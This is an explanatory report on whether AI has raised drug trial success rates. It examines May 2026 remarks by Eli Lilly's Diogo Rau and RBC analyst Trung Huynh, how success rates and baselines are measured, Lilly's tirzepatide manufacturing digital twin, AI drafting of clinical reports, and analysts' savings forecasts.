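# Has AI Improved Drug Trial Success? Eli Lilly, Analysts and the Evidence

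## What was said in May 2026, and how trial success is measured

Drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for new medicines, plan and run trials, tune their factories and handle paperwork. Most drugs that enter human testing never reach the market, and much of the investment in AI is made in the hope of changing that. As of early December 2026, no drug generally accepted as AI-discovered had US approval. Roughly, a drug is AI-discovered if its developers relied substantially on AI to choose the molecule, the part of the body it acts on or the disease it is meant to treat, though there is no agreed threshold for how much reliance is enough.

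### Who said what

Peter Loftus's *How AI is transforming the pharma industry*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 2 May 2026, reported that drugmakers' gains from AI had so far come mostly from streamlined back-office work and faster manufacturing, with little yet from research breakthroughs. Other outlets repeated the statements of two people in the article. Diogo Rau, chief information and digital officer of the US drugmaker Eli Lilly, said the benefits of AI so far were in the parts of the process other than drug discovery. Trung Huynh, an analyst at the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, was unconvinced by the promised jump in trial success rates and said there was no definitive proof yet that AI improves outcomes.

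Rau was talking about where the returns have appeared. Discovery is the work done before anyone takes the drug, so his remark doesn't address how AI-discovered drugs do in trials. The statement about trials came from Huynh, the only analyst Loftus quotes on the point, so "analysts say" would be an overstatement.

The Decoder's *AI is saving pharma billions in manufacturing and back-office work* soon ran the two statements together in its opening list of key points. The first point gives Rau's view of discovery and his job title. The next says there is "no proof" AI is making trials more successful but names no source, so a reader will naturally take it as Lilly's view too. The body of the article does credit Huynh, but the key point also leaves out two important words, "definitive" and "yet". *Searching for drug candidates with AI*, from the German technology site heise, quotes neither Rau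 nor Huynh. It reports the lack of breakthroughs partly by citing Najat Khan, the chief executive of the biotech company Recursion, who blamed a shortage of training data.

Rau has made similar remarks elsewhere. At the opening of LillyPod, the company's Nvidia-built supercomputer, he called AI hype a serious threat to the research itself, according to Fierce Pharma's *Lilly debuts Nvidia supercomputer with fanfare*. In MedCity News' *Lilly's Chief Information & Digital Officer*, he called the idea that AI is an "Easy Button" for drug discovery wildly overhyped. Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, is also cautious. He said that predicting protein structure, probably AI's best-known success in biology, represents perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problem the company faces in drug discovery, according to Fortune (2026). In October he still saw a long road ahead for AI in drugmaking and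 thought people might understand only a tenth of biology, according to *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026), from the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技.

Lilly is still investing in AI. In January 2026 it expanded its partnership with Nvidia into a five-year collaboration worth up to a billion dollars, as heise noted. Rau's remark is best read as a description of results to date, since the company is investing in the hope of better ones.

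### Speed, success and the running of trials

Arguments about AI and drugs tend to slide between three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

- AI finds candidates faster. Recursion designed an experimental cancer drug in 18 months, against an industry average of about four years, according to The Decoder. That saves time and money before human testing starts. It leaves open whether the drug works.
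- AI-discovered drugs succeed more often. This is a claim about the share of drugs that get through trials, and it is the one Huynh doubted.
- AI makes trials run better. Software might help a company find suitable patients sooner, choose hospitals or write the protocol. A trial that runs smoothly can still show that the drug does nothing, though choosing the right patients could also change the result.

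heise's article has a good example of the slide. It starts from the fact that around 90% of development projects fail, and goes on to say that the industry has "therefore" long talked up AI's potential to accelerate development. Acceleration does not follow from that. If nine in ten drugs fail and the industry finds them twice as fast, nine in ten still fail, only sooner. (More attempts per year would mean more approvals per year, which is worth having, but the odds for each drug stay where they were.)

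Industry-wide figures also don't show faster development so far. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the research arm of the health-data company IQVIA, found that trials took longer overall in 2025 and that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months.

### From target to approval

Drug development starts with a target, which is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug can act on to change a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it over many rounds and test the best versions in cells and animals. A compound that passes these tests becomes a candidate for testing in people. In the US, the developer must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and include the animal and toxicity data. Human testing has three phases.

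- Phase I is mainly about safety and dose. It usually involves a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers.
- In Phase II, doctors give the drug to patients, up to several hundred of them, and look for the first evidence that it works against the disease.
- Phase III is the large confirmatory stage, with hundreds or thousands of patients and often a comparison with an existing treatment. Because these trials are bigger and longer, they also produce most of the safety data and are more likely to reveal rare or slow side effects.

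If the results hold up, the company files for approval and the regulator reviews the evidence.

Phase II is the hardest stage to pass. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), Daniel Chancellor of Citeline, a company that tracks drug trials, analysed 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. The success rate was 47.3% in Phase I, 28.0% in Phase II and 55.0% in Phase III, and 91.8% of filings ended in approval. Until Phase II, the case for a drug rests largely on cells, animals and a theory about the target. Phase II is usually the first serious test of that theory in people with the disease, and its success rate is low because the theory is often wrong.

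More programmes now end in Phase I than in Phase II, because all of them have to pass through Phase I. Of 1,000 programmes at Chancellor's rates, about 527 stop in Phase I, 341 in Phase II, 60 in Phase III and 6 at review, which leaves 67 approvals. People often say that most failures happen in Phase II, which was true on older figures. At the success rates for 2003 to 2011 (64% in Phase I and 32% in Phase II), about 360 of 1,000 programmes would stop in Phase I and 435 in Phase II.

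The Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Part of the reason, Chancellor points out, is that companies increasingly enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so that they can drop weak drugs before paying for bigger trials. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, a shorter version of the same analysis from Citeline's parent company, cautions that earlier screening cannot account for the whole drop, because Phase I is still largely a safety test. A low Phase I rate can nevertheless be a sign of good management, because a company with a high rate may only be delaying its failures.

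### Phase success rate and likelihood of approval

The phase success rate is the share of programmes finishing one phase that go on to the next. Some sources use the same term for the share that meet the phase's goal, and the two figures can differ. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) call a trial "completed" when it ends and meets its objectives, but they count the programme as a success in that phase only if the sponsor then moves on to the next. If the trial goes well and the company stops anyway, because a rival reached the market first or the market looks too small, they count the programme as terminated. This kind of success rate therefore depends on business decisions as well as trial results.

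In *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, Muscara and Noll (2026) recorded 4,364 industry-sponsored trials that finished or reached their main endpoints in 2025. This total cannot be used to calculate a success rate for drugs, because one programme can include several trials.

The likelihood of approval is the chance that a drug entering Phase I eventually reaches the market. The usual way to estimate it is to multiply the rates for all the stages:

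Likelihood of approval = Phase I rate × Phase II rate × Phase III rate × approval rate at review

With round numbers close to the industry's, that gives 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.081, or 8.1%.

Under the formula, a gain of ten percentage points raises the likelihood of approval most in Phase II, because that phase has the lowest success rate. Raising the Phase II rate from 30% to 40% brings the likelihood of approval to 10.8%. The same gain brings it to 9.7% in Phase I and 9.5% in Phase III.

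A loss in one phase can cancel a gain in another. Suppose a company's Phase I success rate rises from 50% to 75%, but the extra drugs that get through are weak and its Phase II rate drops from 30% to 20%. Each drug that starts Phase I still has an 8.1% chance of approval, but the company now pays to test more drugs in Phase II. A good Phase I record, for AI-discovered drugs or any others, is therefore little evidence of a higher overall success rate until the Phase II results are in.

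### Why published baselines disagree

Showing that AI has improved trial success requires a success rate without AI for comparison, and published figures for that rate range from below 7% to above 20%.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted drugs and approvals directly instead of multiplying stage rates. Between 2006 and 2022, 18 large companies tested 2,092 drugs in people, and the FDA approved 274 new drugs for those companies. The average likelihood of a first approval was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Lilly had 12 approvals from 108 drugs, or 11.1%. The 14.3% average gives each company equal weight regardless of size, while dividing all the approvals by all the drugs gives 13.1%.

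That is about twice Chancellor's 6.7%, but most of the difference probably comes from how the two analyses count successes and which companies they cover, rather than from the quality of the drugs. Chancellor counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, while Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once, up to its first approval. If a company tries one drug in five diseases and wins approval in one, Chancellor's method gives one success out of five, and Schuhmacher's gives one out of one. Chancellor also covers the whole industry, including small biotechs, while Schuhmacher and colleagues chose large firms with long experience of running trials.

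The effect of method is clearest in the work of Wong and colleagues, who got three very different answers from one database. When they followed each drug–disease pair from Phase I onwards, the likelihood of approval was 13.8%. When they used the usual method of multiplying the success rates of each stage, it was 6.9%. The gap comes from missing records. If the database holds a Phase I trial and a Phase III trial for a drug but no Phase II trial, Wong and colleagues assume that the drug passed Phase II, whereas the usual method counts only the recorded steps. With complete records the two methods would agree. When they looked only at each drug's lead indication, the main disease its developer is pursuing, the figure rose to 21.6%.

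The average success rate also depends on the mix of diseases. In Chancellor's data, the likelihood of approval ranges from 19.1% for blood diseases to 4.5% for respiratory ones. Cancer, at 4.7%, lowers the average because so many companies work on it. In an earlier report, the US biotechnology trade association BIO (2016) put the likelihood at 9.6% overall and 11.9% excluding cancer.

The measured success rate also depends on the period. Successive analyses from the database Chancellor used put it at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016, 7.9% in 2021 and 6.7% in 2024. Chancellor suspects it fell because the easier drugs have already been found, and because crowded fields lead companies to abandon drugs that work but would not sell.

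| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug–disease pairs, each followed along its path | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug–disease pairs, stage rates multiplied | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Lead diseases only, each followed along its path | 21.6% |
| BIO | 2006–2015 | Drug–disease pairs, stage rates multiplied | 9.6% |
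| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Drug–disease pairs, stage rates multiplied | 6.7% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | Drugs at 18 large companies, up to first approval | 14.3% |

The FDA tells the public that about 25–30% of drugs move on from Phase III, roughly half the rate Chancellor found.

The familiar claim that 90% of drugs fail is a figure of this kind. Chancellor traces the 10% benchmark for success to the 2014 analysis. The benchmark covers only drugs that have entered Phase I, so it leaves out the far larger number of compounds that researchers drop in the laboratory, and it does not mean that 90% of trials fail. The 90% figure holds up as a rough average. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered 60 estimates from 25 publications and found a mean failure rate of about 91% for both the 2000s and the 2010s. The mean for the 1980s was lower, at 79.5%,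 but came from much smaller samples. The paper also attributes about 77% of failures to biological causes, mostly drugs that did not work well enough or were not safe. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and they use the result to argue for such methods, but they registered their protocol in advance and took the failure rates from other people's studies.

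Trial success rates have changed little recently. Phase III success improved in 2024, according to IQVIA (2025). Roland (2026) reported in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were unchanged in 2025. A flat industry average is weak evidence against AI, because AI-discovered drugs are still a small part of the total and could do much better than the rest without noticeably changing the average.

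### What proof would take

Counting AI-discovered drugs one by one and comparing their success rate with Chancellor's 6.7% could make it look as if AI had doubled the odds of success, even if only the counting method differed. A fair comparison needs the same unit of counting, the same years, a similar mix of diseases and similar companies.

Even that may not isolate the effect of AI, because an AI company may also raise its success rate by choosing patients or programmes more carefully. Wong and colleagues found that programmes which used biomarkers (measurable biological signs, such as a mutation in a tumour) to select patients had a 10.3% likelihood of approval, against 5.5% for those that didn't. At AstraZeneca, 78.3% of 102 candidates failed between 2012 and 2016, well below the usual 90%, and Chancellor credits the company's strict criteria for deciding which programmes to keep.

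Small numbers are the other obstacle, and they are why "no definitive proof" of improvement is far from proof of no improvement. Suppose AI raises the Phase II success rate from 28% to 40%, a very large gain, and 20 AI-discovered drugs have finished the phase. On average, eight would succeed. But 20 ordinary drugs would do at least that well by luck about one time in six, so eight successes could not rule out either a large improvement or none. Huynh's statement is therefore compatible with AI having no effect, and with AI having a large effect that can't yet be detected because too few drugs have been tested. It is also compatible with early hints of improvement, such as the higher Phase I success that Roland reports for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, in a group that Roland describes as relatively small.

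## The view that AI has paid off in factories and offices

Rau's main example of a return on AI comes from a factory. He told Forbes early in 2026 that Lilly had made more tirzepatide in 2025 than it "possibly could have without AI". Tirzepatide is the active ingredient of the diabetes drug Mounjaro and the weight-loss drug Zepbound. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Eli Lilly accelerates drug manufacturing of GLP-1s with Digital Twins* (2026), a repost of the Forbes article, Rau would not give exact numbers but said the extra output was "material" in Lilly's earnings reports, an accounting term that means large enough to matter to investors.

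In his interview with MedCity News, Rau said drug discovery probably had more potential than any other use of AI in the business, and was also one of the hardest to get right. A new drug takes about ten years to develop, and Rau thinks even flawless use of AI would only cut that to about five, because the company would still have to wait for the drug to work in people's bodies. He told Forbes that medicines from Lilly's current AI discovery work would reach the market in the mid-2030s or later. A factory, by contrast, repeats the same process, and when demand is high Lilly can sell the extra output immediately. The strongest case for this view is that AI pays off first where a company already does the same work thousands of times and can tell quickly whether a change has helped.

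### How Lilly modelled tirzepatide production

Lilly had a pressing reason to increase output. From late 2022 through 2024, the FDA considered its tirzepatide drugs in shortage, which allowed compounding pharmacies to make copies under certain conditions despite Lilly's patents. Rau said the risk of a shortage made the company re-examine a process it thought it could not improve.

Its tool was a manufacturing digital twin, a computer model of a production process that lets engineers test changes before making them in the plant. Rau described the work to MedCity News. Scot Lindsey, Lilly's information officer for manufacturing and quality, described what is probably the same project in Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly taps AI, digital twin technology to boost manufacturing capacity*. The steps below combine their accounts.

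1. Lilly picked a piece of equipment on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the pace of the whole process.
2. The team modelled the machine, the materials going into it and each step of the process. They drew on data from the plant, and the finished twin closely predicted temperatures and performance.
3. They ran a huge number of simulations with different configurations and process steps, looking for the best combination.
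4. They tried the most promising settings in a pilot. The real equipment behaved as the twin had predicted, which Rau said surprised everyone.
5. Lilly moved the new settings into production. Lindsey called the result a "tremendous reduction" in the time the bottleneck step took.

A computer has its clearest advantage over an engineer in the third step. Settings interact, so a higher temperature might speed up a reaction only if the pressure is also right, and changing one setting at a time can miss the best combination. A machine with six settings and five possible values for each would have 15,625 combinations. If each batch took 50 hours and the machine ran 8,000 hours a year, trying them all would take almost a century. A simulation can test them far faster, and a machine-learning tool can usually skip most of them by using early runs to predict which untried combinations are promising.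 Neither Rau nor Lindsey says which method Lilly used, or how much of the twin was machine learning and how much was conventional engineering simulation.

The search has to reject any combination of settings that takes the product outside its specification, because a faster run is useless if it leaves too many impurities in the drug. It may also favor some settings only because the model is wrong about them. A twin built on plant data is most reliable near the settings the plant has already used, so an excellent predicted result far from them may not occur in the plant. The pilot guards against that. Lindsey also wants his staff to understand why the system recommends a change before they accept it. "We don't want any black box," he told Pharma Manufacturing.

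### What a shorter step does to output

All the figures in this example are invented. A machine handles one batch at a time, takes 50 hours over each and runs for 8,000 hours a year. It makes 160 batches. If new settings cut the time to 40 hours, it makes 200. A 20% cut in time has raised output by 25%, because

New output ÷ old output = old batch time ÷ new batch time = 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25

The company gets the full 25% increase in output only if the rest of the factory can keep up. Suppose the next machine in the line needs 45 hours per batch. It can finish about 177 batches a year, so output can rise by only 11%, however fast the first machine becomes. Output would not have risen at all if the company had sped up a step that was not the bottleneck. Lilly's choice of a step on the critical path therefore mattered as much as the modelling.

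Lower quality can also reduce the gain. If 2% of batches failed under the old settings and 5% fail under the new ones, the number of good batches rises 21%, from about 157 to 190. If 22% failed under the new settings, the gain would disappear.

### How much of Lilly's growth came from AI

Mounjaro's sales rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $23 billion in 2025, and Zepbound's rose from $4.9 billion to $13.5 billion. Together they made up more than half of Lilly's $65 billion revenue. If the twin had added 5% to the year's output and every extra dose had sold at the average price, it would account for about $1.7 billion of those sales. Rau's claim of a material effect is therefore believable even if the twin improved output only modestly.

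The same sum shows how little of the growth AI might explain. Sales of the two drugs rose by about $20 billion, and $1.7 billion is less than a tenth of that. (The 5% is a guess for the sake of the arithmetic; the true figure could be well above or below it.)

Lilly was also spending heavily on new plants. In November 2026 it broke ground in Pennsylvania on the latest of ten new US sites since 2020, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly breaks ground in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley on a $3.5 billion site* (2026). That plant came too late to affect the year Rau was describing, and so did a $9 billion site in Indiana, which Citeline's *Lilly Commits Another $5.3bn To Tirzepatide Supply Expansion Effort* reported would not supply finished product until 2026. Earlier expansions may well have contributed, but Rau's account doesn't separate their effect from the twin's.

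It also doesn't separate the effect of the twin from the effect of re-examining the process. Lilly's engineers went back to a process they had considered finished, while facing a shortage and with management watching. They might have found some of the improvement without AI.

Pharma Manufacturing reports that AI has been credited with keeping Mounjaro and Zepbound off the shortage list since late 2024. That is possible, but the extra output Rau described came in 2025, after the shortage had ended. His account suggests that AI may have helped prevent another shortage, but it offers little evidence that AI ended the first one.

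The twin very probably worked, but no one outside the company knows how much it was worth. Lilly checked the computer's prediction on a real machine, which is better support than most corporate claims about AI have. However, Rau declined to say how much output increased, and Lindsey gave no number for the time saved. The most useful missing figures are the hours per batch on the same equipment before and after the change, ideally with another line left on the old settings for comparison.

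There is less evidence for Lilly's other factory uses of AI. Cameras take 70 or 80 photographs of each autoinjector (the pen that delivers the dose) within a few hundred milliseconds, and software checks the images for faults. Rau told MedCity News that AI had basically eliminated defects in medicine containers, but gave no defect rates. He also said AI outperforms people at forecasting demand. Lindsey said Lilly's systems predict how a batch will turn out and flag problems before they cause delays.

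Figures from other companies are often targets. AstraZeneca hopes an AI agent will eventually halve the time the company spends working out how to manufacture a new drug and control its quality, according to Fierce Biotech's *From drug development to M&A, Big Pharmas showcase AI’s ‘measurable impact’*. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said AI was already having a real and measurable impact across the business.

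### Reports, filings and sales visits

Companies have published far more numbers about paperwork, especially about the clinical study report, the long document that describes how a company ran a trial and what it found. Regulators rely on this report when they review a drug. Much of it restates the trial's plan and results tables in prose, a task that suits large language models well.

AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes an AI system that drafts trial reports at the US drugmaker Merck, known as MSD outside the US and Canada. A writer selects the trial protocol and the relevant tables and figures, and the system drafts a report in 14 sections for the writer to edit. Merck says the average time to produce a first draft that people have fully reviewed fell from 180 hours to 80, and that the number of errors, including wrong data, faulty citations and typos, fell by half. Merck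 credits the consultancy McKinsey and its AI arm QuantumBlack with helping to build the tool. An outside firm, Resaro, has tested the accuracy of the system's summaries, but this does not confirm the time savings.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, reports a much more dramatic gain. The company uses Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's customer page, *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, reports that the time for clinical study documents fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Accounts differ on the starting time, which is 12 weeks in *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, a page from MongoDB, the database company that also supplies the system, and about 15 weeks in a Futu News report.

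| Company | Task | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | First draft of a study report, including human review | 180 hours | 80 hours | Merck |
| Merck | First draft of a study report, elapsed time | 2–3 weeks | 3–4 days | Merck |
| Novo Nordisk | Clinical study documents | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes | Anthropic |
| Novo Nordisk | Clinical study reports | 12 weeks | 10 minutes | MongoDB |
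| Novo Nordisk | Drafting of clinical documents | About 15 weeks | Under 10 minutes | Futu News |

Ten weeks of full-time work is 24,000 minutes, so a fall to ten minutes would be a 2,400-fold improvement. Merck's tool made its writers a little more than twice as fast, and the two companies' software can't plausibly differ by that much. More likely, Novo's ten minutes cover only the machine's part of the job, while Merck's 80 hours include the time people spend checking the result. Novo still needs people to do that. Futu News reports that three writers using Claude now do what used to take more than 50, and that the company plans to hire fewer writers but not to lay any off. Needing three writers instead of 50 would be a very large saving even without the ten-minute figure, particularly as Novo reportedly pays less for Claude each year than it pays one writer.

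Timothy Martin of Yseop, which sells drafting software to drugmakers, was more cautious. He told Drug Discovery and Development that time savings on study reports can reach 50–70% but are more typically around 30%. Because a vendor has an incentive to quote the higher number, 30% is probably a fair expectation for an ordinary company. Savings may be larger on short, repetitive documents such as patient narratives, which describe what happened to one participant in a trial. A writer at Lilly, one of Yseop's clients, said each narrative used to take at least four hours, and Martin said a large trial might need tens of thousands of them. At that rate, 10,000 narratives would take at least 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of one person's work.

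Regulatory filings involve the same kind of labour on a larger scale. Companies must compile thousands of pages on a drug's safety, manufacture and clinical results, and keep them consistent across countries, often with the help of expensive contractors. Fick and Erman (2026), in *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*, reported for Reuters that executives at 13 companies said AI was saving weeks on such documents and on trial logistics. Some of these savings were still to come. The German company ITM had worked out how to convert long trial reports into the FDA's format but had not started using the tool, and the Danish company Genmab was planning to automate its work after trials. GSK gave one of the few figures in money, estimating that digital and AI tools, used partly to enrol patients, saved about £8 million on the late-stage trials of one asthma drug. That saving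 is useful but small beside the $2 billion that companies say a new drug can cost.

The Japanese drugmaker Astellas uses AI to plan sales visits. Robinson (2026) reported in August, in *Inside Eli Lilly's Global CRM Partnership With Veeva*, that Lilly is moving its sales staff worldwide to software from the US company Veeva that can automatically write up a representative's meeting with a doctor. The article gives no figures for hours saved or drugs sold. Even with sales figures, the effect of AI would be hard to judge, since a good month may be due more to a new trial result or a rival's supply problems than to better-planned visits.

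Merck says faster drafting gets its medicines to patients sooner. As in a factory, saving two weeks on a report brings a drug forward by two weeks only if nothing else is holding it up. Merck saves between 10 and 18 days per report, at most about half a percent of a ten-year development programme. But a programme involves many such documents, and a Novartis spokesperson told Fick and Erman that the time AI saves can add up to months. Even days are valuable for a very successful drug. Mounjaro and Zepbound together brought in $100 million a day in 2025. But the weeks saved have yet to show up in the industry's overall timelines, which lengthened in 2025.

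### Why the gains appeared here first

A factory finds out quickly whether a change has worked, because the batch finishes within days and laboratory tests show whether the product is good. The machine in the invented example gives 160 such results a year. A company that picks a new target with AI may wait years for one Phase II result, and by then the AI it used is long out of date.

Factories and offices also have plenty of data. Sensors record temperatures and timings on every production run, and a large drugmaker has an archive of past reports. Novo reuses approved text. For example, when an expert approves Claude's description of obesity, staff tell the system to use that wording in later documents about obesity trials. This reduces errors and saves time.

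Success in factories and offices is easy to measure. Companies can count hours per batch, hours per draft and errors per page without giving a drug to a patient. Mistakes also do less harm than they would in a trial. A bad setting in a pilot ruins a batch, and a reviewer can check a wrong number in a draft against the original table. Eli Lilly's *Responsible Use of AI* requires staff to verify the accuracy of everything AI produces, so an estimate of the time saved has to subtract the hours they spend checking.

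Engineers also designed the factory and know what is in it, whereas researchers understand far less about the human body. The success of the tirzepatide twin shows that AI can improve a process that is well understood and closely measured. It is weak evidence for or against AI's usefulness in drug discovery, because a drug's effect on a disease is usually neither well understood nor closely measured.

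Some executives focus their AI effort on research and development, despite the quicker returns in factories and offices. GSK's chief executive, Luke Miels, said the company typically buys off-the-shelf AI for process and cost control and puts its best AI people on R&D, according to Fierce Biotech. If rivals can buy the same tools, office savings are still useful but won't keep one company ahead of another for long.

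### RBC's forecast of $90 billion in savings

In February 2026 RBC, Huynh's bank, estimated that AI could save the US drug industry about $90 billion over five years, or $18 billion a year on average. Yahoo Finance's *Large cap pharma defensive AI winner, says RBC* gives the resulting gain in earnings per share as 5% to 13%. The commonly repeated "up to 13%" is the top of that range.

RBC's reasoning goes well beyond factories and offices. It suggests that AI could

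- shorten the work before human testing by 30–40%
- cut development costs by 20–30% through more efficient trials
- raise manufacturing margins by two to three percentage points.

Only the last of these is about factories, and it would be worth between $1.3 billion and $2 billion a year to a company with Lilly's 2025 revenue. The other two depend on laboratories and trials, where Rau says the benefits have largely yet to arrive or where the evidence is still limited. None of the three is a higher success rate, so the forecast is consistent with Huynh's doubts.

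The Decoder covered the estimate with the headline that AI "is saving pharma billions", although its own summary presents the savings of around $90 billion as a forecast by analysts.

Other forecasters reach quite different figures. The research firm Bernstein expects AI to raise large drugmakers' operating profits by more than 10% and shorten development by about 18 months, but to cut research and development spending by only about 5%, according to AllMind AI's *AI to accelerate drug development, boost pharma profits by 10%, Bernstein says*. RBC's 20–30% is a share of development costs alone, which explains only some of the gap. Strategy&, the consulting arm of PwC, forecasts an extra $155 billion of operating profit in the US by 2030, assuming companies adopt AI on an industrial scale. This isn't directly comparable with RBC's total, because profit can rise through higher sales as well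 as lower costs.

These forecasts are based on little measured data. Brendan Smith, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told Fick and Erman that savings were difficult to quantify, and that investors might have to wait another one to three years to measure how much AI had sped up drug development. Research leaders inside the companies admitted to the consultancy ZS that many of their figures for the return on AI are "finger-in-the-air estimates".

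If the savings do come, they could pay for more new drugs even if trial success rates don't improve. At $2 billion per approved drug, $18 billion a year would pay for nine more approvals annually. But companies would have to spend all of it on research, and RBC counts the savings as profit in its forecast of higher earnings per share.

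## The view that AI has not yet touched the main cause of failure

Savings in factories and offices don't depend on drugs failing less often, and sceptics think the failure rate has stayed roughly the same. Filipova and colleagues found that most failures have biological causes, meaning that the drug doesn't help patients enough or it harms them. Sceptics think AI has mostly improved an earlier and easier step, finding molecules that act on a chosen target, and has done little to show whether acting on that target will help patients.

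The fullest version of the argument is *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), an article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery led by Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery. It calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", according to Primack and Rychlewski's Axios report, *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026). In *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), Bender's co-author David Shaywitz explains that the group adapts the economist Robert Solow's complaint about computers, asking why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics.

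The history of drug research supports this view. Another co-author, Jack Scannell, is known for Eroom's law (Moore's law with the name reversed). He and his colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, which amounts to a hundredfold fall over 60 years. Genetic engineering, genomics and robotic screening of compounds all arrived during the decline without obviously reversing it, so AI would have to do something those technologies did not.

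But an industry-wide decline can hide improvements. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, points out that biologics (large-molecule drugs such as antibodies) have about twice the success rate of conventional small molecules. Drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed as those without it. New technology can therefore raise success rates, but it is still unclear whether AI will.

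### Binding to a target is only one requirement

A molecule that binds to a target is called a ligand. To work as a drug, it must also reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, stay in the body long enough, avoid affecting similar proteins, be acceptably safe and make patients better. A model that scores only how well a molecule binds gives no information about these other requirements.

Bender and colleagues point out that public databases such as ChEMBL and PubChem list over a million ligands with known biological activity, while marketed drugs number only in the thousands. AI could add another million ligands without adding many drugs. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, though, because most of those ligands were never serious attempts at a drug. Chemists make many ligands as research tools, or make hundreds of close variants on the way to a single candidate.

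Daphne Koller, who founded the AI-native biotech insitro, locates the gap more precisely. In an essay that Shaywitz discusses alongside the Bender paper, Koller divides the work into three tasks:

- finding a mechanism that drives the disease
- making a drug that acts on the mechanism
- matching the drug to the right patients.

Most of AI's visible progress has been in the middle task. The industry is getting good at making keys, Koller writes, but often for the wrong locks. (insitro's business depends on the idea that better human data will find the right locks, so Koller has an interest in this diagnosis as well as expertise in it.)

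The best reply is that a drug can fail in Phase II even when its target is right, perhaps because too little of it reached the tissue or it didn't bind strongly enough at a safe dose. Even Koller accepts this in a review of the evidence, and adds that some trials fail because of poor design or execution. A better molecule would rescue some of the drugs that had the right target. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a review from June 2026, describes how AI is used to optimise several properties of a molecule at once, not just binding. It also warns against treating its list of AI-enabled drugs in trials as evidence that AI improves clinical success or reduces failure.

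The strength of this reply depends on how many efficacy failures come from a poor molecule and how many from a poor target, and Shaywitz gives no figure for either. He does think Koller's broader point is well supported, because binding chemistry is the limiting problem much less often than it used to be.

### Where an improvement would save the most

Bender and colleagues also modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and probability of success at different stages of development. They found that better clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect.

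Suppose laboratory and animal work costs $12 million per candidate, Phase I $7 million, Phase II $20 million and Phase III $90 million. The first and last figures are close to estimates from a 2024 report for the US health department, which The Century of Biology cites, and the middle two are guesses. Take success rates of 50%, 30% and 60% in the three phases, and 90% at regulatory review. Half of all candidates reach Phase II and 15% reach Phase III, so

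Cost per approval = (12 + 7 + 0.50 × 20 + 0.15 × 90) ÷ 0.081 = $525 million

The total excludes the cost of capital and of studies after approval. Now improve one thing at a time by 20%.

| What improves by 20% | Change | Cost per approval | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of laboratory and animal work | $12m to $9.6m | $495m | 6% |
| Cost of Phase II | $20m to $16m | $500m | 5% |
| Cost of Phase III | $90m to $72m | $491m | 6% |
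| Failure rate in Phase I | 50% to 40% | $486m | 7% |
| Failure rate in Phase II | 70% to 56% | $411m | 22% |
| Failure rate in Phase III | 40% to 32% | $463m | 12% |

A lower failure rate in Phase II saves by far the most. It raises the number of approvals by 47%. Total spending also rises, because more drugs go on to Phase III, but only by 15%.

Speed matters mainly because money spent early is tied up for longest. Suppose the company spends the money for the four stages ten, seven, five and three years before approval, and capital costs 10% a year. The saving from cheaper laboratory work then rises to 8%, and the saving from fewer Phase II failures to 25%. Finishing the laboratory work a year sooner would save about 4%. That figure excludes any gain from selling the drug a year earlier, which the company could also do.

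Yet much AI work goes into finding ligands. Shaywitz compares this to searching for lost keys under the streetlight, because that is where the labelled data are. For example, the June 2026 review found that most AI-enabled drugs in trials were for cancer, largely because researchers have so much data on kinases, a family of proteins that includes many cancer targets. It did not conclude that AI works better in cancer.

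Comparing equal percentages has a weakness, though, because a 20% cut in the cost of laboratory work may be far easier to achieve than a 20% cut in the Phase II failure rate. If AI cut laboratory costs by 70%, the saving in the example would be 20%, nearly as much as from the Phase II improvement. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review by Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), cites industry estimates that AI could make early discovery 50–80% faster but reduce costs by only 15–22%. If those cost reductions applied to all the work before Phase I, they would save 4–6% per approval.

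### Would cheaper candidates buy more attempts?

Michael Santoro (2026), writing for ProMarket, accepts that AI has transformed the search for molecules but argues that this search was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine. The best answer, from The Century of Biology, is that work before human testing makes up only about 7% of the cost of a drug that completes development, but about 30% of the spending up to the end of Phase II. Discovery is therefore a major expense for small biotechs, which usually sell the drug or find a partner for later trials after Phase II.

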